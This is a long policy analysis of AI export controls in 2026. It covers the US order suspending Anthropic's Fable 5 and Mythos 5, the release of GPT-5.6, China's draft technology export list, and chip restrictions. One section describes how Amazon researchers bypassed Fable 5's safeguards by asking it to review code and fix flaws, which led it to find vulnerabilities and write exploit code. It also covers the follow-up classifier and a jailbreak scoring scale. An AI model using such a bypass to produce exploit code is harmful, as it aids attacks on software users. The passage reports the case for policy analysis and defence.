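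His evidence also covers a short period. Criminals need time to adapt a new tool, find victims and make money, and spies may stay hidden for years. But the harm may also stay limited, because an exploit is only one part of an attack. Lambert notes that to use the Firefox exploit, someone would still have had to set up a website and get victims to visit it. The slow start after GLM-5.3's release counts against predictions of immediate collapse, but it is too early to tell whether the long-term effect will be modest or is only delayed.

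Lambert also thinks open models help balance attack and defence. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is the best-known example, but a single investigation cannot show that defenders gain more overall. A month or two of open access to GLM-5.3 is also too short a time to test the claim.

More time may not settle the dispute unless investigators can learn which models attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic keep records of how customers use their models and can search those records after an attack. Nobody keeps such records for a private copy of GLM-5.3. Published cases will therefore tend to show misuse of closed models more fully than misuse of open ones, so a lack of confirmed attacks with GLM-5.3 is less reassuring than it would be for a hosted model.

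## Export controls on models: the US order of June 2026 and China's draft list

Governments cannot recall a model such as GLM-5.3 once people have downloaded it. Before then, they can forbid the developer to send the weights abroad. If a company keeps its weights private, they can restrict whom it serves. In June 2026 the US government used export law to decide who could use two of Anthropic's closed models. In October China proposed export licences for the weights of its strongest models.

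The United States had planned to control model weights before. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped how many advanced chips individual countries could buy. The rule also created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of some closed models. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the threshold for inclusion was 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations) during training.

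The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. At first the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said only that it would not enforce the rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed the rule, including the control on weights, in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the bureau's statement that the rule "has never been enforced". The rule therefore provides no evidence on whether controlling weights delays anybody. Its control on weights covered only their transfer, not the use of a hosted model.

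### An order that cut off everyone

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Only a licence from Commerce could lift the bar. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

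Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for specific exports. Just Security writes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Lutnick's letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular leading AI model.

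Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Greenberg Traurig points out that many requests come from other companies' software, such as sales platforms and coding tools, so Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees as well as of the people who log in. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off Americans, including the security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws. Those teams presumably still had Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

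*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that such a ban shuts most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at the leading ones were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because the regulations do not count US citizens or lawful residents as foreign, wherever they were born.

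### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when goods or technology might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about military-intelligence users a factual basis. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using section 744.22(b) to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or occupation, as the order did.

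Lawyers also doubted that Anthropic had exported anything. When somebody in France sends a prompt, the weights stay on the company's servers and only an answer crosses the border. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power.

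Commerce could reply that access lets foreign laboratories copy a model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is weak, by analogy with ordinary software. If an American company shows a foreigner the source code of a controlled program, which people can read, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's country. They do not treat the release of object code, the version a computer runs, this way, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer an export.

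Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter concerned the models themselves and named no such items. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, and the United States has used it this way against Russia. But it also exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

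On 18 June members of the House of Representatives asked Commerce about the order's legal basis in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it a week later, leaving open whether access to a model counts as an export. If it does, officials can choose the users of any American model by private letter. If only a transfer of weights counts, they can keep the weights in the country but need the developer's cooperation, or a new law, to control who uses the model.

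### A narrow bypass and an unpublished assessment

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic said in its first statement that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

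Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk, because a foreign intruder who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have done the same work with a Chinese model.

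Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It said that external and internal testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Narrow jailbreaks exist for every model on the market. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model, no leading developer could release anything. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and open procedure based on technical facts.

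Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. Asked about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he denied acting on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said Commerce had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that this work was the responsibility of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

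Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the bypass, and it tested only the technique in the report. An official who learned of the bypass three days after the release could reasonably have feared that variations of it would unlock more, so a short suspension while experts checked would be easy to defend. But Commerce kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days and published no findings of its own for outsiders to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick wrote his letter.

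### The terms on which access returned

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners, US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, along with those partners' foreign employees. Glasswing members abroad waited longer. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

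The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce acted after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic promised to:

- give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards;
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and share its threat reports before publishing them;
- provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research;
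- help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also led to more false alarms during ordinary programming. Since the other models could already do what the technique allowed, the classifier probably inconvenienced programmers more than attackers.

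A proposed scale for judging jailbreaks may prove more useful. Anthropic began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners because developers and governments had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks are serious. It scores a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point, which measures marginal risk. It might score high on ease of use, because asking a model to fix some code takes no special skill. A regulator using this scale would have had to explain why ease of use mattered when the same result was available elsewhere.

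Announcing the outcome, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No law required this approval. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary scheme, under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it and agree on trusted partners for early access. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the scheme. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

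### GPT-5.6 and the government's list of customers

The government applied the new policy to OpenAI before the company's next launch. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

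OpenAI began a limited preview the next day, and the limits lasted about two weeks. Quartz (2026) reports that the company planned to start with 20 partners, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said a staggered release was not how it preferred to work. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported on 8 July that OpenAI would release the model generally the following day, after technical tests and talks with officials.

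Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions, but a White House official denied giving any approval or clearance, saying OpenAI had never needed it. That was legally correct, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, because two weeks earlier it had seen its main competitor lose its two best models within hours.

GPT-5.6 had a staged release in which the government could veto each early customer. OpenAI had chosen its own partners for GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing. Officials may know more than a company about foreign front organisations, but they can also favour or punish firms, and nobody published the criteria. Two weeks gave the government time to test the model and its safeguards, but was too short for outside defenders to repair much.

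### Did the order prompt rivals?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and companies learned from the order not to depend on American AI, and that competitors responded at once. They give three examples and say that none was a coincidence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana AI promised that its Fugu Ultra system would offer "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

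The models came out too soon after the order to have been built in response to it. Graylin and Rosenwasser date GLM-5.2 to 13 June, the day after the order, while other accounts give 16 June. Z.ai could not have built the model by either date, because the main stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months, and preparing a release takes longer still. At most, Z.ai brought an existing plan forward by a few days and rewrote its advertising. Rio's model appeared within two days of the order, so it must also have been nearly finished when the order was issued.

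Fugu came later, in the last week of June. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) explains that it coordinates several existing models instead of relying on a new one that Sakana trained. A company could assemble such a system much faster than it could train a large model, so the order might have sped up Fugu's development. But the system is only as dependable as the models it calls, and another government order could remove one of them. In the same week, the security company 360 launched Tulongfeng, a vulnerability-finding tool that it compared with Mythos. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview since April, so 360 had a reason to make that comparison even before the June order.

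The order may still have changed what customers wanted. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 per cent of the traffic among its top models in 2026. Nearly all of that change must have happened before the order, because the article appeared on 1 July. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, so they are a poor guide to how banks or ministries behave. The article's other examples, such as Singapore's choice of Qwen for its national model, also show a trend that began before the order.

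Better evidence would be OpenRouter's weekly figures from before and after 12 June, contracts that customers cancelled and did not renew once Fable 5 returned, or a budget in which a government cited the order as a reason for spending more. Nobody appears to have published any of these. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate, but it did not say how many took the advice. Legion LegalTech, the one customer known to have gone to court, was trying to get Fable 5 back.

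It is too soon to rule out a lasting effect. The first substitute for AlphaFold 3 took three months to appear and OpenFold's took 17, so a model built in response to the June order might not appear before 2027. The order may also affect trust differently from Anthropic's own restrictions. Commerce took a working product away from businesses that had already built it into their software. Even if they prefer Fable 5, they have a stronger reason to keep a substitute ready than they would if a company had withheld the model from the start.

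### What China proposes to control

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) counts 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, says the draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17. The table gives the main ones.

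| AI technology | Proposed rule | What brings a technology under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code that AI writes and alters to escape detection | Ban | Ability to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| High-performance AI agents | Ban | Use in the same sensitive settings |
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Ban | Developer offers the trained model as a service |
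| Core technology of large models | Licence | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in a global top ten |
| Models trained on "important data" | Licence | Any such data, with exceptions for very small amounts and lawfully public data |
| AI that helps to find software flaws | Licence | Performance on set benchmarks |
| AI chip design | Licence | Processes of 14 nanometres or finer, or advanced packaging |
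| Technology for linking and scheduling AI chips | Licence | Clusters of more than 10,000 chips |

"Important data" is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, and "core data" is more sensitive. The exception for small amounts applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total. The developer must also show that the data did not substantially improve research in the field concerned and that the model will not reproduce it. The ministries treat a model trained on the data as a separate thing to control, so the rule applies even if the original data stays in China.

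The entry on large models is closest to the American rule of 2025, but it covers important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for making training and use more efficient, as well as weights. A Chinese company could therefore need a licence to teach a foreign partner how it trains its models, even if it kept the weights in China.

A model needs to meet only one of the three tests in that entry. The first uses the same threshold as the American rule, and no released Chinese model meets it. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones, and they often use designs that run only a small part of the network for each piece of text, so counting operations understates the size of these models. Judging by its name, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B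 has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion, or about 4 per cent, are active at a time.

The threshold of 2 trillion parameters covers four Chinese models, including that one and Moonshot's Kimi K3. It will soon cover more, because Alibaba announced in September that it would develop models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. But a developer could avoid needing a licence by limiting its model to 1.9 trillion.

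The third test is much vaguer. It covers any model that ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export in overall performance, a specialised ability, usage, safety, training efficiency or other respects. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and published rankings often disagree. GLM-5.3, for example, is far below the size threshold, but CAISI has called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. An official could treat that as a top-ten ranking in a specialised ability, while a company could cite a list that included more closed models and ranked GLM-5.3 lower.

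### Registration now, exemptions later

The bans and licences were only proposals, but the ministries also introduced a registration system that took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final list comes into force, a company must register before it exports any of the 40 technologies. This applies when it sells the technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and the ministries can add other cases. Companies must also register exports that were already under way.

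ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a registration system in earlier revisions of the list. In its view, officials want better data before they decide what to license. Exporters use the form to state the recipient, the intended use and the level of secrecy. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights, since a company that posts weights on a public website signs no contract with the people who download them. Registration gives officials a record of planned exports and who is making them, but it is not a licence.

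The rule on foreign control follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the Chinese government reviewed the deal and had it reversed on security grounds. ChinaTalk expects that the new list would let officials stop a similar sale through export licensing, wherever the company had moved its headquarters.

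The draft would not affect most ordinary use of Chinese models, because foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API. Installing the model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company that used its own overseas data centre might get a licence automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes this as separating an underlying capability, such as a set of weights, from the services built on it. In the American order, by contrast, Lutnick restricted Anthropic's service even though the weights had stayed on the company's servers.

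China's draft controls would not cover technology that is already public through an open release or a research paper, so Kimi K3 would stay available even though it exceeds 2 trillion parameters. New open releases in the licensed categories could qualify for automatic authorisation. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution companies not to treat these proposals as exemptions already in force. ChinaTalk adds that developers have a reason to publish their largest models quickly, before the list becomes final. The draft may therefore speed up some exports in the short term.

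### Preventing misuse or gaining leverage

China's commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI safe and under human control. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a spokesperson warned that non-state groups and other malicious actors might use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

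Others see an attempt to gain industrial leverage. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, said Beijing had chosen three industries in which China has a growing advantage. ChinaTalk describes the existing list as a set of dependencies that China can use against other countries, and notes that recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials. In a precedent from software, Beijing added algorithms to the list in 2020 after President Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The addition gave the Chinese government a say in any sale.

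Chinese officials may not see these motives as competing. Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state media report, likewise presents preventing the "outflow" of core technology as part of national security.

The entries suggest different aims. Concern about misuse explains the ban on self-altering malicious code, the licences for tools that find software flaws, and the ban on exporting methods for making pathogens more dangerous. It doesn't explain the entries on thin solar wafers and barely explains those on chip design. Both sets of entries protect a commercial lead or provide leverage in negotiations.

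Automatic approval of open releases fits neither aim well. Criminal groups can use published weights without supervision, so the rule would let through the exports most useful to the actors the ministry says it fears. Published weights also give China no bargaining power, because it cannot withhold files that others already have. The rule makes more sense as support for Chinese companies, which have won foreign users largely by publishing their models. If the final rules keep approval automatic, the list will do little to slow the spread of capabilities like those of GLM-5.3. If officials begin to refuse some applications, they could cut off the main source of strong downloadable models, including those that Rio and Singapore chose as a base for their own.

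The comment period ended on 15 November. Two days later Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list as a draft, and no final version appears to have followed in the next few days. Until one takes effect, Chinese companies have to register their exports without knowing which exports will later need a licence.

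## Advanced chips: computing power denied and computing power left idle

China's draft list would require a license to export AI chip designs and technology for running large clusters. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, far longer than any developer in the earlier cases withheld a model. Chips are easier to withhold than weights because nobody can copy them. Better chips also come out every year or two, so buyers have to keep buying new ones.

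Few companies can supply a substitute, either. Toner told the podcast 80,000 Hours that any control should be judged by what the other side will do instead. A country refused light bulbs can buy them elsewhere, but only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and mainly American firms sell the software for designing chips. Toner thinks the case for withholding these tools is stronger than the case for withholding chips, because China will stay dependent on American chips if it cannot build its own supply chain. She also thinks the government has enforced the controls on tools poorly while the debate focused on chips.

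### Four years of rules and reversals

The first restrictions came in late summer 2022 and covered two Nvidia chips, as the company confirmed in Nikkei Asia's *U.S. tightens chip export rules to China, hitting Nvidia and AMD*. General controls followed on 7 October. BIS, the export control bureau, has said they are meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the chips most important for military advantage.

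Nvidia then designed the H800 for China, a version of its H100 whose slower connections between chips kept it within the rule. In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a test. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS also added a limit on performance density, so that buyers could not reach the same total computing power with many smaller chips. The new rule covered companies with Chinese parent companies wherever they operated. In December 2024 a third round of controls added over 140 firms to the US trade blacklist. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* quotes the stated aim of limiting China's ability to "indigenize" advanced production.

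Under President Trump, the policy changed direction several times, and Beijing began to refuse what Washington offered. In 2025 the administration blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s when Beijing told companies to stop buying them, citing security. In November 2025 the White House refused to let Nvidia sell the newer B30A chip. A month later, Trump approved the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

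Under the US approval of H200 sales to China, shipments could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, a US laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25 per cent tariff (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). The first deliveries entered China in August 2026, but each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, and gave no reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips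 to China despite US approval*).

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country. The 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" based in China but did not specify whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was among the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

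Washington may have left rental open on purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, suggests that this let officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud firms, and preserved a measure the government could use later.

Estimates of how much computing power China rents differ. The Institute for Progress, cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, expected rented chips to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding over 60 per cent to the computing power China has at home, which would make rented chips nearly two-fifths of the total. Nobody outside the cloud companies can check either figure.

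A BIS rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China and other restricted countries. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, 758 would need about two years to repeat the largest known Chinese training run, of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold therefore allows experiments and small models but not a flagship model.

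Chip sellers must now know who their customers' customers are, and BIS will presume that a seller knows of a violation if a data centre refuses to identify its users. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent company. Chinese firms can no longer easily get foreign factories to make chips they have designed. Some of the burden falls on third countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli chip designers will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

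BIS also claims that this rental has been illegal since 2023 if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that the law gives the bureau all the power it claims, for much the same reason that lawyers doubted the June order on Fable 5. National Law Review notes a larger gap in the rule, which doesn't cover data centres inside the United States because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses access to a cluster in Malaysia may still be able to rent one in Texas, where American officials can watch it more closely.

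### Smuggled chips and their price

China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, about twenty times the value handled by the smuggling network that Gomes described. Customs records can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap is only a rough indication of the scale of smuggling. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Singh, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other developers built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed into China. Some of these developers may have rented the chips.

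Prices show that the leaks do not satisfy demand. CNA's source said a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Blackwell servers cost over 20 million yuan. But Beijing's own import restrictions also keep H200s scarce, and demand for AI rose during the year, so American policy accounts for only part of the increase.

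### How much the controls have slowed Chinese developers

China has much less computing power than the United States. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 per cent. RAND put the American advantage in high-performance clusters at up to tenfold. These totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total from demand, and the result depends mostly on the share of China's chips working at any moment, which it puts at 10 to 30 per cent. Changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100s.

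DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in 2026 while it added servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Moonshot's pause is weaker evidence about the controls, because a popular American service can also run short of servers.

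The most specific reports came in late November 2026, in a Reuters story that The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A few days later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* in Tom's Hardware suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

| Reported or predicted delay | Cause given | Basis |
|---|---|---|
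| GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Partly American safeguards against distillation | Unnamed people, in The Business Times |
| GLM-5.5 may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later | The new rule on rented chips | One unnamed person, in The Business Times |
| Kimi K4 may slip to about mid-2027 | Loss of overseas computing power | One unnamed person, in The Business Times |
| The gap may grow from 3–6 months to 9 | Both causes | A projection in Tom's Hardware, with no named forecaster |

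The new rule took effect only a week before the report, so it cannot explain much of the delay to GLM-5.5 so far. Its effects are still forecasts. Moonshot has released a major model every six months, so K4 would normally arrive in January 2027. The source's estimate implies a delay of about half a year. Moonshot expects intervals of a year or more only if it loses all its overseas computing power, and it was already trying to rent more in Europe. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue.

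Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on rented chips mainly threaten the long first stage of training that flagship models need, while barriers to distillation slow the smaller updates between flagships. A developer can still release a new model without repeating that first stage. Z.ai did so on 23 November with GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. The company claimed that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

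### How much of China's chip effort predates the controls

China wanted its own chips well before October 2022. Toner says Beijing assumed by 2015 at the latest that the United States would one day cut it off, and that American action against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei confirmed the assumption. Huawei introduced its first Ascend AI processors in 2018 and 2019. In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in a cryptocurrency-mining machine. SMIC had made it without EUV machines, which the Dutch government had blocked from export to China since 2019. Toner thinks the controls on manufacturing tools probably did little to increase China's determination, but she is less sure about the controls on chips.

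SMIC went on to make processors for Huawei's phones and AI servers, but Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, and that the figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. According to Tom's Hardware, it would take 25 of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT processors to match one Nvidia Rubin, on paper, at running models.

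Training models on Chinese chips has been harder than running them. In 2025 officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend processors. eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*, relaying the *Financial Times*, says Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they never completed a successful training run. DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips instead and used Ascend chips to run it. The pressure to use domestic chips delayed the model. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, expects to know in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

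China kept pursuing its own chips after Washington offered to sell it the H200, which suggests that American denial was not the main reason for the pursuit. Officials in both capitals seem to have expected the offer to weaken China's effort. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Washington approved the H200 partly because sales might slow China's push for independence, and Reuters describes a Chinese worry that imports would hold back domestic firms. But Beijing took only a small part of what Washington offered. It had also ordered data centres with any state funding to use domestic chips, even if this meant removing foreign ones already installed, according to CNA's *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China*. Chinese officials reportedly planned to permit some H200s for training but to use only Chinese chips for running models.

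Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude from these refusals that China is not racing for the most capable AI above all else. Toner explained an earlier refusal as Beijing bargaining for better terms. A government may also refuse a good product because the supplier has withdrawn similar ones before. If that is the reason, the earlier controls did strengthen the Chinese effort, and lifting them could not reverse that.

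### DeepSeek's response to slower chips

The controls visibly affected DeepSeek's engineering. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training run on 2,048 H800s, whose chip-to-chip connections Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the first rule. To cope with the slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing traffic between chips. They also stored many numbers in eight bits instead of sixteen and activated only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, not counting earlier research and failed experiments.

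Only the traffic management was a direct response to the controls. Google researchers had already published the idea of activating only part of a network in 2017, and cheaper training also saves money for companies with unlimited access to chips. DeepSeek's parent, an investment fund, had also bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed China's interest in efficiency to shortages of computing power and capital, and to Beijing's priorities. Lifting the chip controls would have relieved only the shortage of computing power. The methods were also published, so American developers could adopt them and run them on many more chips.

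### Did the gap narrow because of the controls or despite them?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of tightening controls opened no lasting gap, and that the gap narrowed instead. They suggest that denial may have sped this up by forcing China to build cheaper, open and self-sufficient technology. Supporters of the controls can reply that the gap would have narrowed faster without them. The narrowing alone doesn't show which view is right, because it would be expected under either.

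The difference in computing power helps a little. Suppose Chinese developers had a fifth of the American computing power for their best models, used it equally well, and had no other help. They would then trail by the time it takes training to become five times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, that takes ln(5)/ln(g) years, which is 18 months at g = 3 and 11 months at g = 6. Evaluators have usually found shorter lags on cyber tasks, of four to seven months. Either Chinese developers have concentrated their chips on a few models, or they have used other advantages, such as American research, better engineering and distillation. They would presumably have had these advantages even if they could have bought more chips, which favours the supporters' reply.

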